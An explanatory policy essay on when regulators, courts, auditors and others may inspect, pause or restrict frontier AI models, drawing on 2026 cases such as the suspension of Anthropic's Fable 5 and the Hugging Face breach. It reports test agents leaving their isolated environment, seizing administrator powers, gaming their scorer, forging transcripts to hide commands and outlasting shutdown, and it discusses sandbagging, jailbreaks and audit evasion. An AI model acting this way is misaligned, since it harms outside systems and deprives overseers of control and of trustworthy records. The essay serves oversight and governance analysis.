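# When outside bodies may inspect, pause or restrict a company's AI systems

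## What can an outside body do to an AI system, and which bodies can do it?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their launch. The government lifted the order 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

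Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* described the U.S. ban on a domestic company's advanced model as unprecedented. Outside bodies usually do far less. They read a company's documents or test a model with the company's permission. A body's powers depend on the source of its authority, and the effect of using them also depends on whether the model is still in training, in use inside the company, open to the public through a website, or already on other people's computers.

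### From training to use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and often use the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act also compares models with each other. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Last year's leading model can therefore stop meeting the definition without changing, because newer models raise the standard.

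The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The developer trains the network by feeding it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not the developer approves.

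The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and can remove dangerous material. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it with narrower examples and with rewards for good outputs. Next, they build the model, such as GPT-5, into a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The last two stages are release and monitoring. In practice the stages overlap, and developers keep changing models that are already in use.

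An outside body can intervene at any of these points. Before there is a model to examine, a government can influence pre-training through rules on the chips or data it needs. Once a model can run, evaluators can test it, and a regulator with the right powers can set conditions on its release or act on reports of harm afterwards. A single test before release is a weak basis for a decision, because performance in such tests does not reliably predict risk in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

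Outside bodies focus much of their attention on safeguards, the measures a developer adds to a model or service to prevent dangerous use. Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with several layers of protection. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, analysed patterns of misuse after the fact, and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests or answers.

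A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the launch, the company's own teams, the US government, a British government institute and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also wrote that somebody would probably find one eventually, and that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

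Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The developer can see the traffic, block a user or change a filter quickly. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, as with DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4. The full range runs from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their training data and code.

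A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and some models may never leave the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment. Safeguards tend to be weaker for internal use. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs. Outsiders also see least at this stage, because a model without outside users generates no complaints, press coverage or independent research.

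*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) concluded that no governance of internal deployment existed. Kwon and Casper found that laws passed since then in California and New York do address internal use, although neither defines key terms such as "extensively". Regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, as work still to be done, infrastructure that would alert authorities when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold.

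### From a request for documents to a recall

The mildest intervention is a request for documents, such as safety plans, test results or incident records. It doesn't affect users, but it yields only what the company has written down and the official knows to ask for. Kwon and Casper raise this problem about a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let regulators request code, data and even model weights. Regulators would first have to know which company to investigate.

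Testing a model lets an outside body gather its own evidence. Testers set the model tasks to see what it can do, or attack its safeguards as a hostile user would, which the industry calls red-teaming. How much they find depends partly on their access, which can range from an ordinary user's account to the model's weights. Entering a company's premises goes further, because inspectors can question staff and look at systems that have no outside users. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear facilities who have real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI regulation, under which most duties begin only when a company releases a system to others.

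Documents, tests and visits are all forms of inspection, which let an outside body learn about a model without changing the model or its use. More severe measures change one or the other. The mildest is to require the developer to fix a named fault. One example comes from the events of June, when Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the jailbreak that had prompted the order, although the model was already offline by then. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, so a fix can also inconvenience ordinary users.

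A restriction limits who may use a model, where, or for what, but otherwise leaves it in use. For example, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A restriction can also apply to particular functions, so a developer might have to block cybersecurity tasks but could still allow translation or essay-writing.

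A suspension temporarily stops all use of a system. The broader word "pause" covers a temporary stop to training, to release or to a company's internal use. The June order was worded as a restriction, because it barred users by nationality, but it had the effect of a suspension. Anthropic had no way to sort its users, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Irish Times article *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it applied to internal use as well as the public service.

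The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return a system users already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products. *Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a *model*, but the Act's list of definitions has no separate entry for these measures when they apply to models.

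This order of severity is only approximate, since a company might well prefer a week's suspension of a minor product to giving outsiders access to the weights of its best model.

### Recalling a hosted model and recalling published weights

Recalling a hosted model is mechanically simple because its weights are on servers that a few known companies control. Once those companies cut access, nobody can use the model. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. A recall can also be reversed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

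Once a model's weights are published, nobody can shut off every copy centrally. An authority can order the developer to take down its download page, and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these removals are a real obstacle for many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can still get the model from anyone who has saved it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

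Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. Running and altering the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier they expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors. In principle, an authority could still reach some of those actors through the firms that rent out the computers, but it would have to pursue individual users because it could not recall the model.

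Publishing a model's weights makes inspection easier, because any researcher or regulator can download them and check the developer's claims without asking permission. Intervention to prevent misuse has to come before release, when an outsider can still ask for tests, a delay or changes to the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful filtering of that data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Theft could put a hosted model in much the same position as a published one, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

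### Where the authority comes from

A body's authority over a developer can rest on law, on a contract, on the developer's own agreement or on the consent of states.

| Body | Source of authority | Can it inspect? | Can it advise? | Can it compel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Law | Yes, within its legal powers | Yes | Yes, within its legal powers |
| Court | Law | Through evidence in a case | Not its usual role | Yes, once somebody brings a case |
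| Customer or investor | Contract | If the contract allows it | Yes | Only what the contract provides |
| Private auditor | Mostly the company's agreement | As far as the company agrees | Yes | No |
| Government AI institute | Mostly the company's agreement | As far as the company agrees | Yes | Generally no |
| International body | Consent of states | Only if states agree | Yes | Only if states agree |

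The European Commission, a regulator, has had express power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A court can act only when someone brings it a case. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, that the state be given the power to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

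Customers and investors have only the powers their contracts give them. A customer can stop buying, and Japan Today reported that the US government terminated its contracts with Anthropic. Ending a contract doesn't affect other customers' access, whereas the same government's order in June affected every user. An investor may have negotiated a right to information or a vote, but a large stake doesn't give it the power to switch a model off. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable 5. They shared their findings with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times. The Commerce Department issued the binding order.

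Government AI institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Like private auditors, they mostly examine models with the developer's permission. A US executive order of June 2026 followed this pattern by providing for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). The order did not give the government power to block a release, The Irish Times reported.

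Passing such a test may not protect a company if another part of the government later objects. Unnamed people close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch, days before the department stopped it. If they are right, the testers' approval did not bind the officials who could issue orders.

International bodies have the least direct power over developers, since they can generally do only what states have agreed to let them do. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, is advisory. As Tse and colleagues note, the panel argued in its preliminary report that the world urgently needs shared and standardised risk thresholds. Developers do not have to act on this advice until a state writes the thresholds into law or a group of states agrees on them by treaty.

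## What reasons justify overriding a developer's own decision?

An outside body may have the legal power to stop a model without having a good reason to do so. Companies in a market economy normally decide what to build and when to sell it, so a body that overrules a developer should explain why the developer's decision was not good enough. The reason must also be strong enough for the measure. A reason to read a company's incident records may be far too weak to justify switching off its product.

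### Risks and costs that fall on other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. If a frontier model can injure people who neither built it nor use it, and who never agreed to the danger, then by Mill's principle society may restrain its developer, provided that a risk of harm counts as well as harm that has already happened. Mill accepted that a definite risk counts. A principle limited to past harm could not justify action to prevent a disaster.

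Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet few people would ban driving. The argument from lack of consent therefore needs a further premise about how large the risk is, who benefits from it and how easily the person creating it could reduce it. Society deals with drivers through licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance. Similarly, lack of consent supports conditions on a developer's work more readily than it supports a ban.

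Economists reach a similar conclusion from the developer's incentives. A company weighs its own gains against its own losses, so if other people bear part of the loss (an externality), it will take more risk than is good for society. Courts can partly correct this by awarding damages, but a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with $50 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $50 billion or $200 billion of damage, so the extra damage gives it no further reason to be careful (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof).

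Insurance can help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims will demand precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concluded that insurers should reliably correct the problem for smaller frontier developers. If the largest developers could not pay all the damages they might owe, insurers are unlikely to change much, because these companies already control enormous assets. The study also found far less evidence of distorted incentives for ordinary product accidents and for frequent, minor ones. The argument from cost is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday faults.

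Developers also impose risks on each other. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, so a lab that speeds up puts its rivals' gains at risk as well as its own. This effect disappears in an idealised case where all labs publish their findings immediately and work from a shared frontier, because each lab then bears all the hazard that its research adds. People outside the industry would still bear some of the risk.

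### What only the developer knows

These arguments hold only if somebody can judge how large the risk is. The developer usually has the best information, but it may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold bad news. If a sound decision needs that information, outsiders must have some way to get it. The strength of this argument depends on what developers do when they discover a problem, and several cases from 2026 provide evidence.

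The best-documented incident began at the hosting site Hugging Face. On 16 July the company announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out a long task with software tools, without a person approving each step. The company did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and the agents had left their isolated environment to look for the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

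Hugging Face found the intrusion first. OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity on 19 July, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face a day later. But it had received warnings well before that. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission.
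- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained an administrator's powers over an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

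Nguyen and colleagues blame management decisions and object to the phrase "rogue agents", which they think helps the company's defence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a milder explanation, that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. On either account, people at the company had the information for weeks and nobody there stopped the tests. An outside inspector might also have missed it, but none had the chance to look. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later invited two research groups to investigate but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excluded the earlier warnings.

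The Medicare case took longer to come out. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company said the model had not reached personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to gather more facts first and should have spoken much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

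Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. For a time, Google was one of the few labs that had disclosed nothing (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). One of its Gemini models had broken into three companies during a test in May. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google at the end of July, but Google did not disclose the breaches until a newspaper asked in September (News, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026). Google said that public disclosure was not warranted because nobody had been harmed, and that the model had ended each intrusion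 when it recognised that the systems were real.

Developers disclosed most of these incidents, and OpenAI published far more detail than any law is known to have required. But they chose when to disclose, and in the Hugging Face and Google cases somebody else noticed the problem first. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November and claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI is right, there is less reason to treat it differently from its rivals and more reason to let outsiders examine all of them.

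### Competitive pressure and voluntary pauses

A developer might understand the danger and still feel unable to slow down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains why. A company that presses ahead may win the whole market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may lose its place for good if its rivals press ahead. Pressing ahead is the better choice either way, so every company does it, even if all of them would be better off with a slower race. On this argument, someone outside the race has to set the pace.

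Competing developers may be able to slow down without a government forcing them to, which weakens the premise that restraint always loses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms with no government and describes one way they could do this. The firm that is behind always races. The leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This pacing is easier to sustain if the firms take any account of the losses society would suffer.

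At least one company, OpenAI, paused some of its AI work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it delayed training runs and the release of its Astra model. It also moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). It later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). At the end of September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

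Shelving a finished flagship model is expensive, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But most of these steps came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems, and OpenAI itself decides when it is safe to resume. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls for a slower pace could become "performative restraint".

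A company can also take back a promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that unconditional pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new position resembles the leader's strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm can wait only while it is ahead. Anthropic's restraint now depends on how fast its rivals are moving, as the argument from competitive pressure predicts.

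Collective promises have a similar weakness if they do not limit the pace of research. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still decides how much effort to put into research. Competitive pressure is therefore a good reason for a restriction only if it binds all the main rivals, since the others could move ahead if just one were restricted.

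### National security

Governments have a duty to protect their people from attack, and some AI models could help an attacker. A government may also know of threats that it cannot explain to a company. Officials may therefore sometimes have to overrule a developer without giving their full reasons. The Medicare case gives this argument some support, because a test inside a private American company unintentionally led to unauthorised access to another government's data.

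Secrecy is also the argument's main weakness. Outsiders cannot check secret evidence, so a government could cite security to hide a political or commercial motive. The June order against Anthropic raised this problem because the Commerce Department's own testers had reportedly cleared Fable 5 just days before. Security can also be a reason not to intervene, since a state that slows its own developers may fall behind a hostile one. Other governments may also see a state's protective measures as a threat. After Washington suddenly restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch", according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

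An imminent attack may leave no time for a public explanation. That can justify a short emergency stop based on secret evidence, but the justification weakens once there is time for a judge or another independent person to examine the evidence in private.

### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

A developer's property rights in its model are a reason to treat the developer fairly and perhaps to compensate it, but they do not give it the right to endanger everyone else. The developer paid for the chips and the research, and an order to switch the model off takes away much of what it owns. But even Robert Nozick, one of the best-known defenders of property rights, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that society may prohibit some dangerous activities. He held that it should then compensate people disadvantaged by the ban.

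The objection from innovation is harder to answer because OpenAI also makes it an argument about safety. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, says gradual release is the only known way to make AI safe, since some risks appear only when people use a system in the real world. Greg Brockman, its president, described finishing a system in isolation and then switching it on as the most frightening world possible, Infobae reported. If they are right, a long ban on release could leave developers with more powerful models and less experience of controlling them.

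That is a good reason to prefer limited releases to total bans, but it doesn't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The agents there ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders bore the risk without any gradual introduction. Supporters of shutdown powers also deny that these powers would slow research. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of a US bill to create them, compares the idea to crash testing for cars in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his congressional office. Developers could build what they liked, provided somebody could shut it down if it proved dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car, whereas a shutdown order can stop a product that people already depend on.

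Overriding a developer's decision can also harm the people who use its system. The June order was meant to improve security, but it shut out even the partners who used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who argue that government intervention may mainly protect established companies and their profits. A large developer can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest developers would reduce this problem, but it would exempt smaller companies with dangerous models from those duties.

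The evidence of danger is uncertain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, and it was far from a catastrophe. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents and be slow to disclose it, but much weaker evidence that a model will soon cause mass casualties. OpenAI nevertheless called the intrusion a "warning shot", and a government that waits for certainty may not act until a disaster has happened.

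### When a pause is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic can show how much certainty a decision needs. Suppose a pause costs the developer and its users $500 million. Its expected benefit is the loss from a possible disaster multiplied by how much the pause reduces the disaster's probability. The pause is worth its cost if that benefit is greater than $500 million, so the break-even reduction in probability is $500 million divided by the loss.

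| Loss if the disaster happens | The pause pays if it cuts the probability by more than |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |

Whether an override is justified depends on the worst case, because the possible losses vary so widely. Two officials might agree that a pause would reduce the probability of an accident by two percentage points. If one has a $1 billion accident in mind, the pause saves $20 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the other fears a $100 billion disaster, the same pause saves $2 billion. They can argue about the model's test results for months without noticing that they disagree about how large the loss could be.

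The example also shows how a developer's interests can differ from everyone else's. If the company bore the whole cost of the pause but only a tenth of a $100 billion loss, it would benefit from pausing only if that cut the probability of the loss by more than five percentage points, whereas society would benefit from any cut above half a point. Between those figures, a rational and well-informed developer acting in its own interest would refuse a pause that would benefit society.

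In practice, nobody may be able to estimate the probabilities, and the precautionary principle addresses this situation. Its best-known form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives extra weight to whether a mistake can be corrected. A developer can switch a hosted model back on after an unnecessary pause, but deaths are permanent. Stronger versions put the burden on the developer to show that its model is acceptably safe before going ahead.

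Precaution needs limits, however, because a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost anything. If the disaster would cause a loss of $100 trillion, the $500 million pause would break even by cutting its probability by just 0.0005 percentage points, and no test could rule out a difference that small. A reasonable minimum requirement is a credible account of how this particular model could cause the harm. Officials also have to be just as cautious about the pause, because it might leave hospitals or power companies without a defence when they need it.

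### Why suspicion justifies an inspection but not a shutdown

An inspection usually costs much less than a pause and leaves users unaffected. It can also prevent an unnecessary pause. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect, and the defect would create a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The overall probability of disaster is 0.2%, so the expected loss is $200 million. A $500 million pause on suspicion alone would cost more than it saved, even if it removed the danger completely.

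Now suppose a $5 million inspection would reveal whether the defect exists. Nine times out of ten, inspectors would find nothing and the model could stay in use. In the remaining case, officials would know that a $500 million pause could prevent an expected loss of $2 billion. Inspecting first and pausing only if inspectors find the defect has an expected net benefit of $145 million. Even if inspectors missed half of all defects, the expected net benefit would be $70 million.

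Suspicion can be enough to justify an inspection, and regular inspections of the most capable models might not require any particular suspicion. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, which is a strong reason to inspect but not enough to justify stopping a model, because officials who know less than the company may easily make a worse decision. To stop a model, officials need evidence of a serious danger, and reason to think that stopping the model will reduce it and that a milder measure would fail.

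The evidence an outside body needs also depends on what it wants to stop. By 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal system, and delaying the test would not have harmed any outside customers. An inspector with the same information would have had good grounds to keep the test switched off. Withdrawing a product from every user, as the Commerce Department's order did in June, requires much stronger evidence.

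## How is an AI developer inspected, and can a paid auditor be independent?

An inspection helps officials only if it would find the defect they are worried about. Its usefulness depends on the inspectors' skill, what the developer lets them see, and whether the developer can stop them from publishing what they find. Most inspections so far have been voluntary, so developers have negotiated the terms of access and publication with their own inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. It proposed a stricter system in which auditors would check a developer's safety claims against information the public can't see.

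### From scope to publication

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network. The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, meaning which models and risks the auditor will examine and over what period. A badly chosen scope can make a true finding misleading. The public version of a model may be well protected while engineers use another version without filters, or while the weights are stored on a poorly secured server. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions.

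Next, the two sides agree on what access the auditor will have. The auditor needs enough computing power and a high enough query limit to run many tests. The developer will want to protect its trade secrets and may insist that auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that can see them can train its model to pass.

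The auditor can then test the claim. Testers try to make the model attack a practice network, first with the safeguards on and then with them off. The second run shows how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed. Testers also have to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and confirm that customers use the same version they tested.

Tests reveal little about how the company behaves, so auditors also read incident reports, meeting notes and release checklists, and interview staff. If the company's rules require a senior manager to review the hacking tests before approving a release, the records should show who approved it and when. An interview may reveal that the manager approved the release before the results arrived.

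The auditor's report should give its conclusions, the reasons for them, how confident the auditor is and anything the developer refused to show. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Before an audit report is published, the developer gets a chance to correct factual errors and supply missing context. The auditor should record the developer's objections so that readers can see how it dealt with them. The public usually gets a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. Even a sound report can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

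### What each kind of access can prove

Stephen Casper and colleagues gave an early account of how much access auditors need in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the auditor can search for weaknesses more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also argued that auditors should see training data, code and internal documents.

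Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, a record of the steps they take to reach an answer. Each kind of access is useful for checking different claims.

| Access | What it can help verify | What it cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | A known jailbreak works, or the model gives a dangerous answer | That no other query would produce a dangerous answer |
| Reasoning traces and other internal signals | The model recognised a test, or planned to cheat in a particular run | That the trace is a complete and accurate record |
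| Weights | What the model can do after fine-tuning or without its safeguards | How the company uses the model, or whether it has others |
| Company records and staff | Managers followed their own release rules, or knew about an incident | That the model is safe, or that the records are complete |

Testers can prove that a model is able to give a dangerous answer by getting one, but no number of safe answers proves that it can't, because they may not have asked in the right way. Deeper access reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but its warning follows from the limits of queries.

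Company records can be useful even if the public never sees them. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This allowed METR to assess both the evidence and the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic was still revising the public version, so METR promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could attach an auditor's approval to a document the auditor had never read.

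Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance based on access, time and method. At level 1, which they loosely estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. A level 2 audit takes at least several months, might cost $1 million or more, and relies mainly on direct evidence such as logs, interviews and reruns of the company's own tests. It should catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide a whole training run from it.

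Levels 3 and 4 aim to detect deliberate deception. Auditors would monitor the company continuously and account for its use of computing power, since a secret training run needs chips whose use the company would have to explain. These audits would cost several million dollars a year, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither level was feasible in January 2026. The cheaper audits may find mistakes but are less likely to detect deception, which is a more serious objection to inspection than cost.

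### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal it. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

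OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check how complete the collection was, the researchers took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and tried to trace each one to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

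The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had built a shared message board inside a software store. They used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to find a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had suggested that they were trying to get the answers.

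Some of the evidence was false because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The researchers found only fakes that were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones. An inspector who relies on a model's logs therefore has to consider whether the model could have altered them.

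The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The researchers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It made several errors that they noticed only later, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The most serious limits came from the scope. The seven questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of the company's response. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore explained what the agents did but did not settle whether managers should have stopped them sooner. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full inquiry should also trace such behaviour to its causes, which could take weeks or months.

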